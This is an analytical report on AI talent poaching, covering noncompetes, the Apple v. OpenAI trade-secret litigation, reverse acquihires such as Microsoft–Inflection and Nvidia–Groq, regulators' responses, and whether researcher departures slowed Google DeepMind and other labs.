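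DeepMind's noncompetes have not kept its people from leaving. It had the lowest ratio of hires to departures in Zeki's count, though the comparison is partly unfair because many of its staff work in California, where noncompetes are unenforceable.

### Apple v. OpenAI

A company that cannot stop employees from leaving can still sue if they take trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said these suits have become popular because companies are competing for engineers and other kinds of legal protection cover AI technology poorly.

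The largest current case concerns consumer devices, not language models. In 2025 OpenAI bought io Products, a hardware startup, for about $6.5 billion. Tang Tan, an io co-founder who had spent 24 years at Apple, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July, makes its most detailed allegations against Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI in January. According to Apple, Liu kept a work laptop, used a software bug to access Apple's shared folders from his new job, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Apple also alleges that he coached a colleague he was recruiting on how to copy files without attracting the security team's attention.

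The accusations against Tan concern recruiting itself. Apple alleges that he told candidates still working at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell" sessions. One candidate replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". Apple also claims that OpenAI staff gave new hires an internal Apple document on how the company handles departures.

OpenAI denies all this. It says it was conducting ordinary job interviews and that the lawsuit is an attempt to scare people out of leaving, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

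Apple first offered not to seek a court order if OpenAI accepted five conditions, which 9to5Mac lists. OpenAI agreed to stop accessing Apple's information, stop using or disclosing it, and preserve evidence. It refused to let Apple's experts inspect its devices and accounts, or to search its own systems for Apple's information. On 3 August Apple asked for an injunction, a court order that would have bound OpenAI until the trial.

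Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that on 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over the guides and scripts it used to interview Apple candidates, but refused to give Apple an early look at all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He wrote that OpenAI's complaint about Apple wanting to "rummage" through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous". At a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction but called the proposed inspection of every device a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that OpenAI had only a few bad apples, not 400.

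The two companies then settled that part of the dispute in an agreement that Davila approved on 16 October. OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of the devices and accounts that held it. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the agreement made the request for an injunction moot and did not decide whether any theft occurred.

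OpenAI countersued on 27 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an employee who came from Apple learned its hardware plans and went back after six months. Apple denies using him to get information. OpenAI also accuses Apple of monitoring former employees' personal devices. Three days after the countersuit, Apple told the court it had identified at least 481 stolen secrets and expected to find more, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are 'Tip' of Iceberg* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether either company stole trade secrets.

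### What a suit can and cannot stop

Apple asked the court for the return of its property and information, a ban on their use, and money. It did not ask the court to stop any of its former employees from working at OpenAI. Even if Apple wins everything it asked for, the 400 people will still work for OpenAI instead of Apple. In the terms of the earlier example, the suit can reduce *G* but not *L*.

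Federal law is partly responsible for that. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, under which Apple sued, does not let a judge bar someone from taking a job. A judge can set conditions on the job, but only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know. Some courts have gone further under state law. In 1995 an appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new post at Quaker for about five months, on the theory that he could not help using what he knew. California's courts reject that theory.

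A judge can still keep a person off a particular project. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car programme in January 2016 and founded a startup that Uber bought that August. Google's sister company Waymo sued in February 2017, alleging that he had downloaded about 14,000 files. That May a judge took him off Uber's work on laser sensors but let the rest of Uber's programme continue. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. The judge's order came 16 months after Levandowski left Google, and a frontier lab may release several generations of models in that time.

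The knowledge that matters most in AI research is the hardest to protect with trade secret law. Apple's case relies on downloads and on messages that people left on company laptops. A researcher who remembers that a promising method stopped working on large models can tell her new lab without creating any such evidence, and her old lab will probably never know.

xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how little a court will infer from hiring alone. xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged theft or that the eight used any secrets once they were there, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports. xAI tried again with new details about how OpenAI had recruited one of its engineers, Xuechen Li. In June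 Lin dismissed that version for good. She held that asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

So an American lab that poaches carefully faces little legal risk. It can hire a whole team and question its members about their experience, as long as nobody brings documents or parts. The risk is even smaller in a reverse acquihire, because the source company has agreed to the move and has usually licensed its technology too.

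Lawsuits can slow the hiring lab in other ways. OpenAI's hardware chief has to testify under oath, and engineers who handled Apple's files may have to be kept away from the parts of a design that those files describe. If a lawsuit frightens some people out of leaving, it also protects the source lab a little, and OpenAI accuses Apple of intending this. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) notes that both companies may have to reveal how they recruit and develop products.

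### What six or twelve months is worth

A noncompete applies from the day a researcher leaves, and the former employer does not need to prove theft to enforce it. It delays a competitor's access to both the researcher's labour and their knowledge, which lose value at different speeds.

The earlier formula for research speed can be used to estimate the effect of the lost labour. Suppose ten researchers would add 8% to the hiring lab's effective research labour and labour's weight is 0.4. Having them would make the lab about 3.1% faster, so each month they sit out delays it by about one day.

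Poached researchers' knowledge is most valuable when the hiring lab is behind, and only until it catches up. Meta, for example, was about 4.4 months behind OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026. A rough assumption is that the value of the researchers' knowledge falls steadily to zero over that time.

| Length of the bar | Progress the hiring lab loses from missing labour | Value of their knowledge left on arrival |
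|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 100% |
| 3 months | 3 days | 32% |
| 6 months | 6 days | 0% |
| 12 months | 11 days | 0% |

By this estimate, a six-month bar eliminates the advantage of hiring from the leader, and another six months adds only five or six days. The advantage actually declines more slowly, for two reasons. Researchers know about their lab's unreleased work, and if that puts the lab three months further ahead, a hire who waits six months still brings about a fifth of the original value. Practical skill at running large projects also lasts much longer than knowledge of any one method. Both reasons apply mainly to senior people, which may be why DeepMind would want to bar some of them for a year.

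None of this helps the source lab do its own research. It loses the researchers' work from the day they stop, just as it would without a noncompete, and also pays their salaries while they wait. Its research benefits only if the clause persuades people to stay, but full pay makes the wait easier to accept.

The effect on the whole field is larger than either company's gain or loss suggests, because nobody uses the labour of a researcher who is sitting out a noncompete. If 100 researchers would otherwise leave in a year, noncompetes deter 8 of them, as in Michigan, and the other 92 each spend six months idle, the field loses 46 years of skilled work so that companies can keep eight people. If the clauses deter 31, the loss is still about 35 years. Without noncompetes, poached researchers would move straight from one frontier lab to another.

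## Companies that lost their core team in an acquihire

A reverse acquihire, in which a company agrees to let its staff leave, is the most extreme form of poaching because a startup can lose nearly all its people within days. If losing people can stop a research programme, it should do so in these cases.

### How Microsoft hired most of Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own large language models and offered a free chatbot called Pi. It had raised $1.525 billion, according to VentureBeat. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI division and Simonyan as the division's chief scientist. About 70 of their colleagues went with them.

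Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal as a possible merger, so its workings are unusually well documented in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The CMA removed the sums before publication, but American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from a centre-right think tank, gives the two main ones. The deal had five parts:

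1. Inflection and its shareholders promised not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft paid $30 million for the promise and made it a condition of the job offers.
2. Microsoft offered the employees jobs. Almost all of them resigned and signed new contracts.
3. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
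4. Microsoft lent some of the engineers back for a time, to help Inflection's new staff.
5. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

The promise not to sue cost less than 5% of the total and removed the risk of a case like Apple's against OpenAI. Microsoft told the CMA it needed the licence for a similar reason, so that its new staff could use what they knew without infringing Inflection's rights. Microsoft also said it had no interest in buying Inflection, because it already had a chatbot and did not want Pi's users or brand.

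Acquihires also appeal to buyers because they are faster than mergers. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a large purchase of shares or assets, and a merger can then take months or years. Hiring people is not a purchase of shares or assets, so the new staff can start within weeks.

### What became of six startups

Five similar deals followed, though Meta's also included a large shareholding.

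| Startup | Buyer and date | Staff who left | Own leading models a year later | Business since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Almost all | No | The Pi assistant, after a period selling to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About two thirds | No | Software agents for businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About a quarter | No | Chat with invented characters |
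| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | The chief executive and a small group | Never its business | Training data and testing |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About a sixth | Coding models only, under a new owner | Coding tools |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | About 90% | Never its business | Cloud computing |

Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, turned the company toward business customers and away from "chasing superintelligence", as Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) put it. In August 2024 the company capped free use of Pi to save computing power. It has since returned to consumers. In July 2026 it launched Pi Journeys, which is meant to help people through changes such as becoming a parent, and said its products run on "custom fine-tuned models" (Inflection AI, 2026), which usually means existing models with some extra training.

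Adept was building agents that operate ordinary office software when its founders left for Amazon. The company said that developing general models as well as a product would have required spending too much of its attention on fundraising. It planned to build agents on the models it already had.

Character.AI lost a much smaller share of its staff, about 30 of 130 people, but they included both founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It gave up training large models anyway, and its interim chief executive blamed the cost. By 2025 it was running its characters partly on freely available models from other companies.

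Windsurf recovered best. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 of roughly 250 staff. Within days Cognition, a competing startup, bought the rest of the company. Cognition soon laid off some staff and offered the rest buyouts, but it kept the product going and released a new coding model that October. Cognition built it on a freely available model, which is much cheaper than pre-training one from scratch.

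Scale AI lost few people but many customers. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 4 February requesting an investigation of these deals, Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties after Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. These customers no longer wanted to share their training plans with a company so close to a competitor. Scale would probably have lost them even if Wang had stayed.

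Groq designed chips for inference, the work of running a trained model to answer users. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the designs and hired the founder, Jonathan Ross, and the president, Sunny Madra. About 90% of the staff were expected to join them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Groq now rents out computing instead. Groq (2026) announced in August that it had 13 data centres and had raised $1 billion since June. The new money valued it at $3.5 billion, about half its valuation eleven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*. Nvidia also planned to invest in the round.

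Groq's data centres use Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia developed from Groq's technology. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) describes racks that each hold 256 of the chips. Groq now buys from Nvidia a kind of product it used to sell in competition with Nvidia.

### Did the exits end the programmes?

All three startups that had been training large general models stopped after their founders left. Losing their core teams may have ended these programmes, but the founders may also have left because the programmes were already in trouble.

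Accounts differ on how strong Inflection was before the deal. An article published by the National Association of Attorneys General in September 2026 describes a formidable company that had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year earlier. The CMA, which had read Inflection's internal documents, found a weaker company. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was the tenth most visited of those the CMA compared, far behind the ninth, and was barely gaining users while others grew. Several competitors did not know Inflection well enough to give an opinion of it.

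The CMA's evidence is better than the valuation because it is more recent and comes from inside the company, whereas the valuation reflects what investors hoped for in mid-2023. Inflection's research was stronger than its business, though. The CMA judged Pi about as capable and accurate as many of its competitors, but Inflection had few customers to help pay for its next model, which would have cost more. Adept and Character.AI also said they stopped because training was expensive. At all three companies, the team's exit probably brought forward a decision that the founders or investors would have faced within a year or two.

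Groq is a clearer case. Investors had valued it at $6.9 billion three months before the deal, and OpenAI was reportedly considering Groq's chips. Nothing suggests that its chip design was failing, and the company changed its business when the designers left.

Even Groq doesn't show how a frontier lab would cope with losing researchers, because a reverse acquihire takes away more than people. The payment goes largely to investors, who then have little reason to fund a new team. The Next Web reported that six months after Nvidia's money cashed out Groq's investors, Groq asked them for $650 million, but for its cloud business and not for new chip designs. Microsoft's deal with Inflection also gave Microsoft access to compute clusters, apparently ones that Inflection had been using, so replacement researchers would have needed new chips too.

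OpenAI lost researchers to Meta in 2025 but kept its chips, its investors and its incentive to rebuild. The startups are therefore closer to a worst case for a company that loses staff to a competitor. They suggest that money and leadership can matter more than headcount. Character.AI stopped training large models after losing a quarter of its staff, while Windsurf, which had a new owner ready to pay, carried on after losing a sixth.

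### What the buyers got

Nvidia announced its Groq 3 chip in March 2026, less than three months after its deal with Groq. Advanced chips take much longer than that to design, so most of the work must have happened at Groq, and Nvidia was paying largely for a nearly finished chip.

Google released Antigravity, a coding tool from the former Windsurf team, four months after its deal. Amazon released Nova Act, a model for controlling a web browser, nine months after its deal with Adept. The model came from a lab that Adept's co-founder David Luan set up at Amazon. Microsoft tested MAI-1-preview, the first large model from Suleyman's division, in August 2025, 17 months after its deal. Users in blind comparisons ranked it well below the leading models.

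Microsoft's slow start had other causes. It already had OpenAI's models for its products, and its contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on the most advanced systems until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. But the case shows how a team can keep its members and still lose time. The CMA thought Microsoft had gained a team with shared projects and ways of working that could start at once, but the team spent much of its first year on Copilot, Microsoft's existing chatbot. In the terms of the Alder and Birch example, Inflection's *L* was almost total and immediate, while Microsoft's *G* arrived late.

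The buyers paid about $9 million per person hired from Inflection, $60 million per person from Windsurf and $90 million per person from Character.AI. These figures overstate the price of the people because the money also paid for licences and bought out investors, but most of the buyers had little use for the startups' technology.

The $90 million figure largely reflects the value Google put on Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. He left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he and De Freitas had built there, and the two founded Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's models and rehire both men. It made Shazeer a technical leader of Gemini.

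Google released three major versions of Gemini while he was there and largely caught up with OpenAI, but hundreds of other people worked on those models, and nobody outside the company can tell how much he contributed. He left for OpenAI 22 months after returning. If the whole payment had been for him, Google would have paid about $123 million for each month he stayed.

Google may have made it easier for Shazeer to leave by paying so much at the start. He owned a large part of Character.AI and reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, money he kept when he left. Nvidia seems to have been more careful with Groq's staff. According to Axios, they received cash for the shares they already fully owned, and Nvidia replaced the rest with its own stock, which they receive over time if they stay.

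### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

Buyers might want a team partly so that nobody else can have it. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), by Jean-Michel Benkert, Igor Letina and Shuo Liu, models when it makes sense. Two competing companies can each acquihire the staff of a startup that competes with neither, and the company that gets the staff becomes a stronger competitor. In the model, a company may hire the staff even when they would be more productive at the startup, which can leave consumers worse off and make the employees' jobs less secure.

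In an invented example, a team is worth $1 billion to its startup but would add only $0.8 billion to the profits of either of two large companies, Cedar and Elm. If one of them hires the team, the other loses $0.5 billion in profits to its now stronger competitor.

| What Cedar expects | The most Cedar will pay | Will the startup sell? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else wants the team | $0.8 billion | No |
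| Elm will hire the team if Cedar doesn't | $0.8 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.3 billion | Yes |

Elm makes the same calculation, so the bidding can reach $1.3 billion. At that price the winner pays $0.5 billion more than the team will earn for it, and the loser's profits fall by $0.5 billion. Both would have been better off if neither had bid. The startup's investors gain $0.3 billion, and the team does less valuable work than before.

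The extra $0.5 billion is worth paying only if the rival would otherwise get the team and could not find another as good. Inflection does not meet these conditions, because someone the CMA interviewed named other teams just as capable of building its products, and Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection as a competitor. Windsurf fits better, because OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion and Google hired its leaders as soon as that deal fell through.

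Groq is the best example. In a March letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cited a Reuters report that Nvidia's deal "shut down" OpenAI's talks with Groq. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. The senators also argued that the non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology is worth less to other companies now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia.

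Meador's phrase is still a poor description of these deals. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia all released products from their recruits' work, so they hired mainly to build. Keeping the team from competitors may have raised the price they would pay, but this effect should be smaller when there are several strong competitors, because they all share the benefit.

An acquihire also stops keeping researchers from competitors once they leave the acquirer. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), the management scholar J. Daniel Kim used US census data on startup acquisitions to compare employees who joined through an acquisition with similar regular hires at the same companies. About 33% of the acquired employees left within a year, compared with 12% of the regular hires.

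Kim's explanation is that acquired employees, unlike ordinary recruits, did not choose their new employer. Reverse acquihires should therefore retain people better, since each employee accepts an individual offer, although someone whose startup is about to become a shell has little real choice. A buyer in California cannot use a noncompete to stop employees from joining a rival, so it has to keep paying them enough to stay for as long as it wants to deny the rival the team. American Action Forum also sees a difficulty for regulators, because it is harder to argue that hiring employees harms competition if they are free to leave.

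### What regulators could change

On 16 January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, announced that the agency would review acquihires. He was worried that companies were arranging deals to avoid having to notify regulators, though he also blamed the previous administration for "trying to block all deals". American Action Forum expects the FTC to start by ordering companies to explain how and why they use such deals. The agency could then publish guidance or change the notification rules.

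Requiring companies to report these deals would bring back the delay they avoid by hiring. The standard waiting period for an American merger is 30 days, and it grows by months if the agencies ask for more information. But the FTC would have to define which hiring deals count without covering every company that hires several people from the same employer. A court also recently struck down the FTC's last changes to the notification form as arbitrary.

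When the senators wrote to the Justice Department in February, it was examining whether Google had structured its Character.AI agreement to avoid scrutiny. The department began asking the same question about Nvidia's agreement with Groq soon after the companies announced the deal, and it has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, while the senators cite $20 billion. Nvidia called the Groq story an example of "the American system working as designed".

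Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the case is hard to prove because antitrust cases depend mostly on who controls a business. On paper, Groq stayed independent when it sold Nvidia a non-exclusive licence. The government's best argument may be a federal rule, quoted in the U.S. Senate letter, that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid reporting a deal and to judge the deal by its substance.

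British law defines a business by its activities, so the CMA could ask whether Inflection's work had continued inside Microsoft under the same people. Microsoft argued that individuals had simply chosen new jobs, and that it would have hired some of them even if the others had refused. The CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, because the team, its know-how and the licence were worth more together than what Microsoft could have got by hiring on the open market. It still cleared the deal because it thought Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

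An American court would face the same second step. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main merger law, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, including future competition. The National Association of Attorneys General article cites a 2023 ruling on cancer tests in which an appeals court accepted a market made up mostly of products still in development. It also cites a case in which the Supreme Court found that a coal company's past sales exaggerated its strength because it had few uncommitted reserves left. Conversely, a startup with good researchers and no sales could have more future strength than its sales suggest, but the government would have to convince a court of what the startup would have become.

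The Justice Department could seek fines from Nvidia, but Stanciuc doubts it could undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify regulators was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or roughly $19 million a year, which is a tenth of a percent of the $20 billion deal. No court can make Ross and his engineers return to Groq. A judge could order Nvidia to share more of the technology, but Groq already has its old designs and lacks the people to develop them.

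These inquiries probably won't affect poaching between frontier labs. When Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers, it bought no licence from OpenAI and paid its shareholders nothing. If regulators make reverse acquihires slow or risky, some large companies will go back to buying startups outright, while others may hire the founders one at a time and leave the investors with nothing.

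## What departures did to the leading AI labs, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a startup emptied by an acquihire, a frontier lab that loses researchers to a rival still has its chips, its investors and hundreds of people who know the work. Google DeepMind in 2026 is the best test of how much those resources help. Several of its most senior people left within about two months, its main model was overdue, and reporters interviewed enough of its staff to work out whether the departures or the delay came first.

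### Google's year

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it beat virtually every rival on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. Google also led the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks, in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. However, users ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro only seventh in coding.

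Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that in April, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. In May Google presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised it for June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July.

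The best-known departures began in June, when Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Two days later, Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, also went to Anthropic.

On 5 August, when Hassabis gave up daily management of the lab, Pichai's memo named only two of the people leaving to found Discovery Loop, Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the startup's website also listed Quoc Le, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean. One newsletter reported that Dean had joined Anthropic, but the website and the other press accounts contradict it. Shazeer had already left, so Koray Kavukcuoglu was the only one of Gemini's four technical leaders still at Google.

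Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had still not appeared in early September. Google had meanwhile released four models in its smaller, cheaper Flash line in 106 days, and Fortune (2026) reported that the best of them ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased when Google gave its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google opened the new model to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it at 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and put Google back among the top three labs.

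### Did the exits cause the delay?

The June exits came too late to have caused Google's slump. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that many of the mistakes dated from the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding. An employee who worked on model training gave the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), though this may be the same person. That explanation fits the seventh place in February and Cai's report that Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro because it trailed in coding and other areas in internal tests.

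The delay, about three months from the June target to Argon's first appearance, was also longer than the departures could easily explain. By the rough estimate given earlier, losing ten strong researchers sets a lab back by a few days to three weeks, unless one of them was the only person who could do an essential job. Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing Gemini's development for more than a year before the reshuffle, so Google had somebody in place.

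The delay partly caused the departures. Current and former employees told Nolan that people left out of frustration at being behind, because of aggressive offers from rivals, and to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Low morale may then have slowed the work further. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people burn out.

Two of Cai's sources blamed a shortage of chips and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left too few resources for coding. 肖圆 cites a report that in December 2025 Google set up a committee, including the heads of cloud, search and DeepMind, to divide its chips. Researchers whose project had used up its share had to borrow from other teams and repay them with favours such as help with debugging. Google was also selling chips to Anthropic on a large scale. Anthropic may have slowed Gemini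 more by buying chips from Google than by hiring Google's staff, although Google chose to sell the chips.

A better argument for blaming poaching concerns people who left before June. SemiAnalysis wrote on 7 August that it had told clients months earlier that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, partly because so many people had left its reinforcement learning teams. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and labs use it to teach models to do long coding tasks, where Gemini was weak. The timing also fits. But SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many people left, and it sees the deeper cause as a slow and timid company culture, not the loss of Dean or Shazeer.

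Google disputes that it had an exodus. It told Axios that it lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accept. Those figures could be accurate even if the departures hurt Google, because an attrition rate counts a technical leader of Gemini as one person. The eight leavers named here equal about 0.2% of the roughly 3,300 people Google credited on its 2025 Gemini 2.5 report.

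Gemini 4 lifted Google out of eighth or ninth place less than eight weeks after SemiAnalysis doubted that it would. SemiAnalysis had also put the chance that Google would ever again build the best model at basically zero. Argon did not quite disprove that forecast, since Anthropic's best models scored higher.

The gains came where Gemini had been weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored about 4% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether a model can finish long tasks by typing commands into a computer, while Argon scored 57%. An improvement of that size in the months the leaders left would be surprising if they had been holding coding back or keeping the lab going.

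Losing them may still have hurt Google. Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 before August, so Argon is partly the work of people who have since left, and any effect of losing them on later models may not show until 2027. Some of the damage may never show in a ranking. According to Cai, staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams.

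Rivals also gained little at first from the four founders of Discovery Loop, who were among the most experienced people in the field. The company intends to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, but it had no staff and no office on the day of the announcement.

### The same question at other labs

Other labs lost larger shares of their leadership than Google did, and most of them kept releasing models.

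| Lab and period | Who left | Share | Released in the following year | Other things that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Almost nobody, but more than 700 threatened to | Over 90% of staff | GPT-4o, o1-preview | The board gave way within five days |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Chief scientist, technology chief, chief research officer and others | Most of the research leadership | o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 | Trouble with pre-training |
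| OpenAI, June 2025 | Eight researchers, to Meta | About 0.3% of staff | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Trouble with pre-training, then more compute |
| Thinking Machines, late 2025 to July 2026 | Four co-founders and at least three others | Four of six co-founders | Its first models | Pay, few chips, unclear products |
| xAI, to March 2026 | Every co-founder except Elon Musk, reportedly | Eleven of eleven | Grok 4.5 | Very large supply of chips |
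| Alibaba's Qwen, January to March 2026 | Technical lead and at least two team leaders | Unknown | Newer Qwen models | Backing of a large company |
| Google DeepMind, June to August 2026 | Three of four Gemini technical leaders and five others | About 0.2% of Gemini's contributors | Gemini 4 Argon, after two months | Neglect of coding, shortage of chips |

Of the leading labs, OpenAI came closest to losing its whole staff. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and the compute to use it. If the staff had left, it would have been the largest reverse acquihire to date, and one made without OpenAI's agreement. The board reinstated Altman. Because hardly anyone left, the episode is weak evidence of how fast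 a lab recovers from departures, but it shows that staff who threaten to leave together can overrule a lab's board.

OpenAI's losses in 2024 were more gradual. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in May, John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic in August, and Mira Murati left in September, on the same day as the chief research officer. OpenAI still released o1 in full that December. Its lead over other labs shrank during the next year. The departures may have slowed it, but competitors also learned to copy the new kind of model, which would have reduced its lead even if the departures had no effect.

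The eight researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in June 2025 had worked mostly on reasoning, post-training and images. OpenAI released GPT-5 about six weeks later, too soon for their absence to matter. Google overtook OpenAI that November, but if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI had been struggling with pre-training, the weak point was outside the eight's main areas of work. By July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* placed GPT-5.6 Sol behind only Anthropic's models.

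OpenAI's most damaging departure happened earlier, in 2021, when a group of its researchers left to found Anthropic, whose best model now ranks above OpenAI's. OpenAI built GPT-4 without them, so the direct loss of output was probably modest. The harm came from the competitor they built, and building it took them five years and billions of dollars of compute.

Thinking Machines, the startup Murati founded with former OpenAI colleagues, was much more vulnerable to departures. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and two more researchers reportedly left the same week. In July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

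By January, Thinking Machines had released only one product, Tinker, a tool for adapting other companies' open models. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) lists several reasons for the departures besides rivals' offers. Young labs cannot match the cash pay of large ones, may struggle to get enough chips, and ask staff to accept riskier stock. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that some people at Thinking Machines had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product.

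The same researcher suggested that Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired the three, saw a chance to disrupt the startup's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. Bloomberg had reported that the startup was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation. This is one person's guess about Simo's motives, but if it is right, poaching can hurt a young company even when the recruits do no useful work in their new jobs. The tactic would hardly work against Google, which does not depend on venture capital. By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI again.

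Thinking Machines has survived the loss of two thirds of its founders and gone from having no model of its own to having a respectable one. Its Inkling 2 Mini is a small open-weight model, which means the company publishes the model's weights so that anyone can run or adapt it. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored it at 20, against 58 for the leading model, and rated it among the most capable for its size. The company might have got there sooner, or aimed higher, with its team intact.

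xAI is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks a lab depends on its stars. By the end of March 2026, all eleven people who had founded it with Musk had reportedly left. In August Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, listed xAI among the companies with models ahead of Google's. It had one advantage that departures could not remove, because its parent company, SpaceX, had a great deal of computing power. SemiAnalysis describes both SpaceX and Meta as renting out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back for research.

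The leader of Alibaba's Qwen coding models went to Meta in January 2026. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the Qwen models, resigned in March, and the Chinese press reported that the head of post-training left too. In August, Xiao Yuan (肖圆) still judged Qwen's models better than Google's Flash models. Lin had left only five months earlier, so his team probably contributed a good deal to those models.

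In all these cases, nobody knows what the labs would have built if everyone had stayed. Still, if losing leaders by itself slowed a lab by half a year or more, the delay should be visible in at least one of the larger labs, and it is hard to find.

### What Meta's recruits produced

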